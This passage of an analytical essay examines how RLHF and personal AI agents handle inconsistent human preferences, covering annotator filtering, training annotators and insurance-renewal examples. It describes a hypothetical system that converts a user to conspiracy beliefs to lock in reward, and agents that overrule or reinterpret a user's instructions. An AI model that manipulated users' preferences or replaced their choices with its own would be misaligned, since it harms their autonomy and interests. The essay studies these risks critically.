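Slips probably don't explain every inconsistency, because Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. The hardest distinction is between a preference formed on the spot and no preference. The researchers admit that the two can produce identical ratings, and they mostly tell them apart by asking whether the content gives anyone a reason to care.

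They also treat stability over time and across wordings as a sign of a genuine preference. Thoma's defence of Bernheim and Rangel applies here too, because steady answers can be better evidence even if the unsteady ones aren't mistakes. The proposal is to exclude or discount non-attitudes, never to replace them, so it doesn't require an inner agent who knows what "Hi there!" is really worth.

### Two groups of students and one score

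Hidden context can make people look inconsistent even when each of them knows exactly what they want. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that affects the feedback but isn't part of the reward model's input. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The reward model's input includes the replies but not the users' incomes.

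Suppose 80 per cent of the students are well off and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 10. Mentioning the grant then gains students 1.2 units on average. But 80 per cent of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so at β = 1 the reward model scores the reply that omits it about 1.4 higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two replies, the Bradley–Terry scores rank them by Borda count if a developer compares all pairs equally often. This voting rule scores each reply by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Suppose 60 per cent of the students are well off. They like essay advice best, then a reply with both essay advice and grant information, then grant information alone. The other 40 per cent like the combined reply best, then grant information alone, then essay advice alone.

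| Reply | Against essay advice | Against both | Against grants alone | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Grants alone | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The combined reply gets the highest score, although 60 per cent of students prefer essay advice to it. That may well be a good result. But if the developer had left out the reply about grants alone, which no student ranked first, essay advice would have won by 60 to 40.

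The well-off students could also get their way by lying. If they claimed to prefer grants alone to the combined reply, the combined reply's count would fall to 40 per cent and essay advice would win with 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives annotators this kind of incentive.

They also find that none of this does any harm if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, because the scores then rank the options by average benefit. In other cases, even unlimited comparisons may not reveal that ranking, because a comparison records which reply someone preferred but not how strongly.

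The theory treats moods and irrational errors as hidden context too. But it assigns every person a complete set of scores in each context, so it can describe a student whose answer depends on income or tiredness, but not a student who has no view. Its mathematics also can't be used to decide whether a context, such as hunger, should count.

### What annotators believe about the machine

An annotator's beliefs about the AI system are another kind of hidden context. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from the cliff. Someone who thinks the trained car will drive perfectly should prefer the short road, while someone who expects it to swerve should prefer the long one. These two people can give opposite answers even if they agree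 completely about the value of time and safety.

The usual models score a clip of driving either by what happened in it or by how good each action would be if the car drove perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues instead score each action by how good it would be if the car then drove as the annotator expects it to. In a study with human participants, they found that changing people's beliefs about the system's abilities significantly changed their preferences, and that simple interventions could do this.

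Under their theory, annotators should also hold the beliefs that lead to the best-performing system after training, which in practice means being realistic about what it will be able to do. In simulations, annotators who assumed a perfect driver often produced a worse result. A developer can correct such a belief, like a gambler's false belief about a coin, without second-guessing anyone's values. If two annotators still disagree after learning how often the car swerves, they probably differ about how much risk is worth taking to save time.

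### Feedback as a survey and as a rulebook

Survey researchers have long worried about whether respondents understand a question the same way. One annotator might take "helpful" to mean informative and another might take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may answer consistently for years, so asking them again would never reveal the difference.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgements. They find that RLHF falls short of that field's standards on several counts, including whether the questions measure what they are meant to and which population the annotators represent. They also see RLHF as content moderation, because it determines what a system may say. Developers tell annotators in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements.

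These two purposes call for different treatment of an unusual answer. If an annotator finds a refusal insulting, her answer is evidence of what people think in a survey, but a failure to apply the rule in content moderation. A developer may need to do both jobs, but if it discards her answer for breaching its policy, it can't present the remaining answers as what people prefer.

Outsiders can rarely check which of the two a developer has done. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

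*AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, names five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI and lists "biased and context-sensitive judgement" separately from "plural and contested values". The distinction is useful because both can produce the same split in the data. If annotators divide 60–40 over a medical reply because a confident tone misled some of them, better evidence could bring them together. More evidence may not change the same split over whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement, and a developer who treats the 40% as biased in that case has taken a side in the dispute.

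Even so, an annotator whose answers change with context isn't necessarily biased. In the workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe human values as both latent and context-dependent. If they are right, an annotator may have underlying values that still don't give one correct answer for every context. They also ask how to correct for biases in feedback, and any such correction would first have to specify which context's answer to keep.

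### Repeats, reasons and an "unsure" button

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking each annotator 5 to 8 per cent of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember their answer. On a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent would add only $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to estimate the quality of a whole dataset but not to judge an individual with much confidence. An annotator who matches her earlier answer 16 times out of 20 could have a true consistency rate from about 58 to 92 per cent.

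When repeating a question exposes an inconsistency, the annotator's written reasons help explain it. If she wrote "balanced" beside her score of 87 and "evasive" beside her score of 54, the developer would know that she had weighed different qualities and could ask about each separately. But people can make up a reason for an answer they gave without one, so a written reason is weaker evidence than a prediction that comes true. For example, the developer could predict that she will score a more direct reply higher for candour and lower for balance.

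An "unsure" button lets annotators say they have no view, and Ghafouri and colleagues advise against penalising anyone for using it. Some annotators will use it to avoid hard questions, but the larger problem arises if the developer then drops the unsure answers, as Christiano and colleagues dropped "cannot compare". Suppose 60 of 100 annotators are unsure, 30 pick reply A and 10 pick reply B. With the unsure answers dropped, the best-fitting score gap is the same as if all 100 had voted and 75 had picked A. To avoid this, the developer would have to keep the abstentions and limit how strongly training favours A.

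A reward model can also give each reply a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one on data in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without labelling which were which. The replies explained 53 per cent of the estimated variation in scores, compared with 89 and 77 per cent when the researchers used only one kind of comparison. The lower percentage for the mixed data showed that the method had detected that information was missing.

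They then scored each reply by the bottom of its range instead of the middle, and tested this on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply on 25 per cent of the prompts, compared with 13 per cent for the best version of the new method. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. They tested reward models here, not finished chatbots.

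Contested values, careless reading and non-attitudes can all produce a wide range of scores, so the range alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Scoring a reply by the bottom of its range makes sense for instructions that could get someone killed. For the question about Kanye West, it would favour whichever reply nobody strongly disliked, which is probably the noncommittal one. The developer has to decide whether a chatbot should be that cautious about celebrities, because the annotators' scores don't settle that question.

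## Annotators taught to answer as the model assumes

A developer can teach annotators beforehand to answer in the way the model assumes, rather than work out afterward which of their answers are slips. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a simple driving game. They wanted to change how people turn their goals into answers without changing the goals.

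### Two ways to judge the same drive

In the game, a van moves around a grid of streets. An ordinary move loses 1 point, collecting a coin gains 1, reaching the destination gains 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. Participants compared pairs of short clips, usually three moves long.

Suppose the van starts six moves from its destination. In clip A it drives three moves in the wrong direction and finds a coin on the last square. In clip B it drives three moves towards the destination.

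| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Score so far | −2 | −3 |
| Most it can still earn | 42 | 48 |
| Best possible final score | 40 | 45 |

The most common theory in RLHF, called partial return, assumes that people compare the scores so far, which favours clip A. A rival theory, called regret, assumes that they compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible driving. Clip A falls short by 5 points and clip B by none, so regret favours B. With β = 1, the logistic rule predicts that 73 per cent of people will pick A under partial return and that more than 99 per cent will pick B under regret. Picking B is therefore a mistake under partial return but the expected choice under regret, although both theories use the same points.

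A third theory matters only when the game involves luck. It compares how much each clip improved the van's prospects, so a lucky result counts in a clip's favor, while regret depends only on the decision. The differences between the theories mostly disappear when annotators compare single chatbot replies, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect them to matter when developers train language models on longer tasks.

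### Showing, training and rewording

The researchers tried three ways of bringing people's answers closer to a chosen theory. In the first, they showed people each clip's score so far, or its regret, without telling them to use it. In the second, they taught people to calculate the score so far or the best possible final score, then let them practise with feedback. In the third, they changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked some people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

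The table gives the share of answers that matched the chosen theory, first in a comparison group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the numbers | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
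| Reword the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers and training people had clear effects. Training in regret did not carry over to a new game about a spaceship, perhaps because people found the calculation tiring. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, and only for partial return. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, a question worded to encourage the third theory significantly shifted answers towards regret instead.

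The evidence from the smaller groups is weaker than it looks, because each person labelled about 50 pairs and the significance tests treated those answers as separate observations. Ten people's habits could account for much of the pattern. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 participants in the main training experiment and 33 of 60 in the main rewording experiment for misunderstanding the game or preferring a clip that ended with a sheep. In the training experiment, they excluded nine people from each of two groups but only one from the group taught regret.

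Training also made people more willing to rank the clips. Out of 500 pairs, the comparison group answered "can't tell" 27 times, compared with nine for people taught regret and three for people taught partial return. The researchers discarded those answers. A rule that ranks nearly every pair will reduce indecision, so the drop doesn't show that people discovered a preference they already had.

### A goal supplied in the instructions

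Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught every participant the points system before asking for any comparisons, because they needed to know the goal to measure how well people reported it. The study therefore shows that people can learn to report a given goal in a chosen format, but it doesn't show that they had a goal of their own and can't show that the training left such a goal unchanged.

Participants taught partial return had to say which path had "the highest score so far". Anyone can find the correct answer by adding up the points, just as they could calculate the cost of an electricity tariff. It is therefore reasonable to exclude people who prefer to hit the sheep, because they have misunderstood the instructions, but an annotator comparing two condolence letters has no points system to misunderstand.

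There is still a good case for teaching annotators this way. "Which path do you prefer?" could refer to what has happened so far or to what is likely to happen next, and a developer who knows which question people are answering will interpret the answers better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that even a developer with a perfect description of how people choose might want them to follow a different theory that is easier to compute with. This is close to regularisation, and it is defensible if the developer presents the answers as replies to a specific question.

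But people can follow a rule without accepting it. After the training experiment, the researchers asked participants how often they had agreed that the rule always selected the better path. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people taught regret averaged 6.3 and people taught partial return averaged 4.2. Both groups' choices matched the rule they were taught about 75 per cent of the time, so a developer who saw only the comparisons would not know that one group had more doubts about its rule.

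A closer fit to the theory did not guarantee a better result either. When the researchers used partial return to infer the points system from the answers of people trained in partial return, the inferred system led to good driving less often than one inferred from untrained people's answers. They attribute this at least partly to a shortage of clips that ended at the destination, and adding 50 artificial comparisons of that kind helped. They could detect the problem because they knew the real points system. A developer working with ordinary annotators would have seen the improved fit but had no known points system to check the result against.

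### How a filter can confirm its own rule

A model becomes entrenched when its assumptions shape the data that would otherwise test them. In training on human feedback, this could happen in five steps:

1. The developer adopts a normative model, which determines which answers count as mistakes.
2. The developer discounts conflicting answers or trains annotators not to give them.
3. The remaining answers fit the model better.
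4. The developer takes the better fit as evidence that the model was right.
5. An AI system trained on those answers helps to judge the next round, and flags the same kinds of answer again.

Suppose 1,000 annotators choose between a certain $100 and a gamble with a higher average payoff, and 600 take the gamble while 400 take the $100. One developer believes rational people maximise their average winnings, and another believes they take the certain money. Each uses a filter that removes 75 per cent of the answers that break the developer's rule and, by accident, 5 per cent of those that follow it.

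| | Gamble | Certain $100 | Agreement with the developer's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, "maximise the average" | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| After that developer's filter | 570 | 100 | 85% |
| Original answers, "take the certain money" | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| After that developer's filter | 150 | 380 | 72% |

Both developers now have data that seem to support them, although no annotator has changed an answer. For the developer who favours gambling, the best-fitting gap between the two scores at β = 1 rises from about 0.4 to 1.7. If that developer recruits another 1,000 similar people and filters their answers the same way, agreement will again be about 85 per cent, which could easily be mistaken for a successful replication.

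The mistake is in the fourth step. Filtering is harmless, and often useful, when something outside the data supports the rule, as logic does in the Linda problem. The developer then doesn't need the improved fit as evidence.

### Evidence for parts of the loop

Research from 2025 supports some of these steps, but none of the three studies below follows real annotators through every step. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that assisted labels can make a model look better. Some people labelled quotations unaided, using a list of 20 subjective categories, while others did so by reviewing a language model's suggestions. The study scored the models against each set of human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed labels and wrong ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.79 against the assisted labels, 0.32 higher than against the unaided ones. Llama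 also averaged 0.79 against the assisted labels, an increase of 0.35.

People may have been right to accept some of the suggestions. The categories are subjective, so the unaided labels aren't a perfect standard either. But a developer who used only the assisted labels would be testing each model against answers influenced by that model's own suggestions, and couldn't tell good suggestions from merely persuasive ones.

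*Preference Leakage* (2025) concerns the last step, in which AI systems judge other AI systems. It found that a language model used as a judge favours models trained on text written by related models. The average score for this bias was 19.3 per cent when the judge and the model that wrote the training text were related by inheritance and used the same instructions, 8.9 per cent when they only belonged to the same series, and 2.8 per cent when they came from different series. Because the study tested only models, it supports the idea that a judge can pass its preferences on to later models, but not that human annotators will adopt them.

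*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a wider loop, in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added confidence, and then learn from what those people write next. The authors fear that this could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, they found that the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. They call this the first real-world evidence of such a loop. The drop is suggestive, but a new release can also attract different users or encourage different tasks, and a narrower range of concepts doesn't show that anyone's beliefs became more fixed or less true.

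For the discounting step, Horter and colleagues' automated bias judge has been applied only to simulated annotators. The complete loop is therefore a plausible risk that has not been documented, although its parts have been observed separately.

### Inconvenient feedback

Entrenchment can happen without bad intentions, but a developer with bad intentions could use the same tools. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) raise three questions and leave them open: whether the "true" values behind people's answers correspond to anything real, whether correcting the answers might remove valuable information, and whether someone could abuse the ability to correct them to remove inconvenient feedback.

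Correcting people's answers can lose information. Conitzer and colleagues mention research in which people became indecisive when asked for moral judgements about who should receive a kidney. A developer could treat the indecision as a behavioural effect and estimate what each person would have said without it. That would produce a complete ranking of patients but hide that people found the choice too hard to make.

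An answer that looks biased may also be deliberate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed an AI system would learn from those answers, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. If an annotator always rejects risky financial advice because she doesn't want a chatbot to give it, a filter for loss aversion would discard what she was trying to communicate.

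A company's annotators might keep marking down replies that urge users to continue chatting, and the company could abuse the correction method by classifying those ratings as negativity bias and discounting them. From outside, this would look the same as an honest correction. Anonymity, an ordinary test of fair voting, would not expose it either. A voting rule is anonymous, in the sense Conitzer and colleagues use, if two voters can swap ballots without changing the result. A filter that depends only on the answer passes this test because it treats every annotator who gives that answer alike. It is still unfair because it gives some answers less weight than others, as in an election where a vote for one candidate counts a twentieth as much as a vote for the other.

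### Systems that change the person

A filter changes which answers count without changing the people who give them. An AI system in regular use could also change what people want, and then even their complete, unfiltered feedback would seem favorable to the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this possibility with mathematical models and invented examples, without data from real users.

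In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates them at first, so the first one scores −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores 100. If the system adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment, the total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three, so it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Learning Bob's preferences once and holding them fixed doesn't solve the problem. If the developer asks him after his conversion, the best policy is to keep him a believer, and to win him back if he starts to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again later may not help, because as a believer he will sincerely ask for more of the same.

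Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such a system. They classify correcting for cognitive biases as "privileged reward", where the developer selects one version of a person's preferences as the correct one. They note that this requires a normative choice and can even lead a system to move people away from the chosen preferences. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If a system treats that ambition as his true preference and encourages him, he becomes a poet and finds he hates it.

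One of their own proposals would allow only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system at all. That would protect Bob, but in his case the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. They conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical.

### Keeping the model open to refutation

The simplest precaution is to keep every original answer beside its corrected version, with the reason for the correction. In the gamble example, anyone could then recover the 600–400 split and try another rule. This works for filters but not for training or rewording, which take effect before the person answers. For those, the nearest equivalent is to ask some untrained people a neutral question, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did with their comparison groups. To detect changes like Bob's, a developer would also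 need answers from people who haven't been using the system.

A developer can also set aside a random sample of uncorrected answers for testing. A model trained on the filtered data would predict that 85 per cent of people take the gamble, but 60 per cent actually do. Under the usual penalty for inaccurate probabilities, it would score about 0.86 on the uncorrected sample, where lower is better. Predicting 50–50 every time would score 0.69, so the filtered model describes these annotators less accurately than even guessing, a failure that the 85 per cent agreement had concealed.

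The score on the untouched sample measures how far the developer has departed from what people said, so a poor score doesn't prove that the correction was wrong. If most annotators had made an arithmetic error, a model that gave the right answer would also score poorly. The developer has to justify the departure with other evidence, such as a proof or a recorded outcome.

Comparing rival models helps to show where such a justification is needed. In the driving game, every theory ranks a safe clip above one that ends with a sheep, so correcting an annotator who prefers the sheep clip doesn't depend on which theory the developer favours. The theories disagree about the coin, so whether an annotator made a mistake there depends on the theory chosen. In the training experiment, the comparison group's answers matched regret 68.8 per cent of the time and partial return 53.7 per cent. A developer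 who trained everyone in partial return and measured nothing else would not have learned that people without that training were closer to regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest going further and collecting separate sets of answers under different theories. In their lottery example, partial return captures that winning is better than losing, while regret captures that buying a ticket was a poor decision. Both are worth knowing, and a developer who trained annotators to report only one would lose the other.

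Finally, annotators could contest corrections. The developer would show them the flagged answer and the reason for flagging it, and restore its full weight if they stood by it. If people often stood by answers flagged under one rule, the developer would have reason to suspend that rule, much as the average agreement of 4.2 should make a developer hesitate over partial return. But paid annotators may be reluctant to object. Workers needed an approval rating of at least 99 per cent from earlier jobs to join the experiment that displayed the numbers, and someone whose income depends on such a rating has a reason to accept a correction she thinks is wrong. Contesting a correction would therefore have to carry no risk to her pay or rating.

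## An AI agent that chooses for a user with inconsistent preferences

An annotator's answers help train a model that other people will use, whereas a personal AI agent learns from the instructions or past choices of the same person it acts for. It might book her flight or renew her insurance, for example. If it corrects what it takes to be a mistake of hers, she may find out only after she has been charged.

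*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes between an agent doing what a user instructs, what she intends and what is good for her. It reports that technical researchers widely agree that agents should not follow instructions extremely literally. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent might buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller wanted to avoid but did not rule out in her request.

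### When a correction is paternalistic

Many philosophers take their definition of paternalism from Gerald Dworkin. On this definition, an agent treats a user paternalistically if it interferes with her freedom or autonomy, without her consent and only for her own good. An agent that points out a cheaper insurance policy and leaves the decision to her isn't paternalistic, because it doesn't interfere. Nor is one that switches her policy after she asked for the cheapest, because it has her consent. Switching her policy because the insurer pays the agent's developer a commission is worse than paternalism, but it isn't paternalistic, because the agent isn't acting only for her own good.

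Sunstein distinguishes paternalism about means from paternalism about ends. Suppose a driver wants the quickest way home and turns into a blocked road. A car that reverses out by itself corrects her means, while one that takes her to the gym because exercise would do her good replaces her goal. Both are paternalistic if she hasn't agreed to them, but the first is much easier to justify because she would probably accept the reason as soon as she heard it. The distinction is only useful if the agent can identify her goal.

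### One renewal and three agents

Suppose Carla's home insurance is due for renewal. Her deductible is the part of a loss she pays before the insurer pays anything. She can choose a deductible of $500, or save $100 a year by choosing one of $1,000. Each year, 4 in 100 customers like her make a claim, always for more than $1,000 and never more than once. The lower deductible therefore costs her $100 a year and saves her an average of $20 a year.

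The user's past insurance choices conflict. Two years ago, a comparison site listed the higher deductible as standard and offered to lower it for $100, but she kept the higher one. Last year, her insurer's own site listed the lower deductible as standard and offered $100 off for the higher one, but she kept the lower one. This year she tells her AI agent to renew her policy.

An agent that complies literally renews the $500 deductible, which is defensible at these prices. But it would also renew it if the insurer now charged $600 extra for the lower deductible. Carla would then be paying $600 to save at most $500, so she would lose money whatever happened, just as the customers who switched to a more expensive electricity tariff did.

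An agent that purifies Carla's preferences applies expected utility theory. In 96 years out of 100, the lower deductible leaves her $100 worse off, and in the other four it leaves her $400 better off. That adds up to $9,600 lost and $1,600 gained, so the lower deductible is worth buying only if a dollar matters more than six times as much to her after a large loss as in an ordinary year. The agent considers that unlikely and buys the higher deductible. This is a reasonable guess if Carla has $20,000 in savings, but if she has $700 until payday and can't borrow, a dollar might easily matter six times as much after a loss. She may also be paying to avoid worry, which the calculation leaves out.

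An agent that asks the user could start with a factual question, such as whether she could find $1,000 at short notice. It could then ask about the trade-off, but "Would you pay $100 to lower your deductible?" and "Would you give up $100 off to keep it low?" may get different answers, as the two websites did. Asking both questions would reveal the conflict, but the agent still wouldn't know which answer to follow.

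*Distill* (2026) studied an interface that helps people clarify instructions to a hospital robot, using two versions of a task that differ in the same way. In one, the researchers gave participants the goal that a patient must have ibuprofen and a doctor must have an X-ray file. They could then observe whether the interface guided people to that goal. In the other, participants decided for themselves what the robot should achieve, so the researchers had no goal to compare the result with. Carla's renewal is like the second version, and she could form her preference while answering, as Savage may have done.

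### When people want their intention followed

Horter and colleagues cited their own research on robots, *Should robots comply with our instructions or intentions?* (2026), as evidence for following people's intentions over their literal words. They claim only that people want this under some circumstances, so the finding doesn't justify reinterpreting what people say in general.

An article from the University of Oxford gives two examples of robots handling faulty instructions. If someone asks for a tomato and the house has none, the robot could ask whether a similar ingredient would do. If someone asks it to put the dishes in the dishwasher and some are clearly not dishwasher-safe, it could check before acting. In both cases the goal is fairly obvious, but the instruction won't achieve it. The $600 deductible is similar, since nobody buys insurance to lose money in every possible outcome.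 At a price of $100, Carla's instruction contains no evidence of a goal that the lower deductible would defeat.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers her underlying preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows her orders literally. They also analyse how this advantage shrinks when the robot has a mistaken model of how rational she is or of what she cares about. An agent that leaves out Carla's worry or her empty bank account is mistaken about what she cares about. Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should decide when to obey but lean towards obedience. Their argument assumes that the person has underlying preferences, so it gives the agent no reason to overrule Carla if she has none about deductibles.

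### Instructions against past choices

Ellis and Huang tested whether people convey their preferences to an agent better by describing them or by making choices. Their 267 American participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and then made 13 new choices. Participants had a reason to write useful instructions, because an agent's choices could determine their bonus. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 each person's instructions and another copy that person's first 13 choices, then compared both copies' predictions with the new choices.

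| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Instructions the person wrote | 71% |
| Instructions Claude wrote from the person's first 13 choices | 73% |
| The first 13 choices | 74% |

Choices worked better than instructions by a small but statistically clear margin. Two choices from the more difficult or more revealing questions were enough to match the written instructions. Since Claude's written summaries did almost as well as the choices, Ellis and Huang conclude that words can convey these preferences but people struggle to find the right words.

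The study counts a person's later choices as their preference. Some questions tested for patterns like the one in Savage's gambles, where people take the safer option in one pair and the riskier option in a related pair. An agent that reproduced such a pattern scored full marks, and one that corrected it lost marks. This is a sensible standard for an agent meant to stand in for someone, and it doesn't require an inner rational agent. But it can't show whether the choices were good for the person, and it would give Carla's agent two targets, one for each website. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear when they say one thing and choose another, for example because they are impatient.

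Accurate prediction doesn't show which choices were mistakes either. A standard expected utility model with random error, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75 per cent of the new ones, and a version of prospect theory did about as well. The expected utility model treats the safe-then-risky pattern as an error, while prospect theory treats it as part of how the person values gambles. A developer who wanted to correct people's choices would have to choose between the models on other grounds.

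The agents were less accurate for people whose choices were inconsistent. The researchers counted up to four departures from expected utility theory in each person's first choices. Each additional departure was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with past choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. But people who choose carelessly may also write careless instructions, which could produce the same result.

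Letting users decide how their agent learns about them might avoid paternalism, but it may not get them the more accurate agent. Participants chose which of the two agents would act for them. Excluding those for whom the agents were equally accurate, only 56 per cent picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were poor. Consent still matters morally, but it is weak evidence that a method suits the user.

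When an agent had both the user's instructions and her past choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. A user whose instructions conflict with her past choices may therefore get a different result depending on which company's agent she uses, without being asked which should count.

### Whose preferences the agent follows

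An agent may also have leanings of its own. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, offers a mathematical way to detect them, without experimental data. In the model, the agent follows the user's preferences with probability α and its own the rest of the time:

P(agent picks x) = α × P(user would pick x) + (1 − α) × P(agent alone would pick x)

Suleymanov calls α "compliance" and the similarity between the two sets of preferences "alignment". The distinction matters because a fully compliant agent with very different preferences looks exactly like a well-aligned one until its compliance drops.

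Suppose a user would pick the lower deductible 75 per cent of the time, the agent alone would pick it 25 per cent of the time, and the agent defers to her 80 per cent of the time. The agent then picks the lower deductible 65 per cent of the time. If we swap the two sets of preferences and let the agent defer only 20 per cent of the time, the result is again 65 per cent. Suleymanov shows that an analyst who sees only the agent's choices can never rule out such a swap. With at least four options, the analyst can generally work out both sets of preferences, and so how far apart they are, but not which belongs to the user. An analyst who also sees the user's own choices can tell which set is hers.

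The model defines a user's preference as a fixed set of scores, much as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and Carla doesn't have one. An agent that copied her faithfully would choose half the time as she would on her insurer's site and half the time as she would on the comparison site. Its choices would be a mixture of two sets of scores. In the model, that pattern indicates an agent with its own preferences. Someone auditing only its purchases could conclude that it disobeys her half the time, when the inconsistency is hers. Checking her own choices should expose the problem, because they would not fit a single set of scores either.

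### Sunstein's choice engines

In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), Sunstein argues that consumers often lack information and have biases that lead them to harm their future selves. He thinks AI-powered "choice engines" could save them money and time and protect their health and safety. He wants people to keep a great deal of freedom to choose because they care about different things. He also warns that self-interested companies could use these systems to exploit people, and that the AI may have its own biases.

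The case is convincing for the $600 deductible, and a choice engine that found it would help Carla. For the $100 deductible, the engine has to decide whether her caution is a bias or something she cares about, which is the same difficulty as in Sunstein's cafeteria. Freedom of choice also protects her less when the engine acts for her instead of making a recommendation. A cafeteria customer can see the fruit and reach past it for the cake, but Carla can reverse her agent's decision only if she learns about it in time.

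An agent that overrules her should at least have a reason she would recognise as her own. "This policy costs $600 more and can never save you more than $500" is such a reason, and she can accept it without a theory of rational choice. "Your choices imply that a dollar matters six times as much to you after a loss" may or may not be such a reason. On hearing it, she might ask the agent to switch her policy, or she might reply that she sleeps better with the lower deductible. The agent can't truthfully describe the switch as what she really wanted until it has heard her answer.

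### Sugden's opportunity criterion

Sugden's opportunity criterion holds that it is in people's interest to have more opportunities to get whatever they might want, whether or not those wants are consistent, so he would not ask what Carla really wants. On this view, an insurer serves her well by offering both deductibles at prices that reflect their cost, and nobody has to decide which one she ought to buy. Sugden also thinks citizens may want those who act for them to respect choices that depend on context. Carla might say she was content with what she bought on each site and doesn't regard either purchase as a mistake.

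This is an attractive criterion for designing a market, but it gives little guidance to an agent that has to buy one policy. The agent may receive both prices as a plain list, with neither deductible presented as the standard one. To respect her context-dependent choice, it would have to decide which website to imagine her using. The criterion does favour a policy she can change after seeing what the agent bought, rather than, for example, a three-year contract with a heavy cancellation fee, but it doesn't settle which deductible the agent should choose first.

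### Standards for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards suited to its social role instead of with anyone's preferences. They argue that RLHF already works this way to some extent, because annotators usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not whether it suits them personally. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't claim certainty about what a person wants or assume that a preference from one context applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It may put the person's deeper values ahead of an immediate request, and it may refuse to help the person harm others.

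This comes closer than literal compliance or purification to what a considerate human assistant would do about the renewal, which is to object to the $600 charge, explain the $100 choice and leave the decision to Carla. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people often know how to trade cost against quality. Renewing insurance is about as narrow as those tasks, yet Carla has no settled view of how much security is worth. A developer would need to check whether a user knows how to make the trade-off, rather than infer it from how narrow the task is.

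Someone also has to set the standard. An insurer might say that a good assistant protects its user from large unexpected bills, while a consumer group might say that it stops her from overpaying. Both sound reasonable, but they would lead to different deductibles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate and agree on the standards, but insurers and developers have more money and time for this than Carla does. The public can reasonably set rules for bail judges, who act on its behalf, but it has a weaker claim to decide how much Carla should spend on her own peace of mind. An agreed standard would therefore be better suited to governing how the agent consults her than which policy it chooses.

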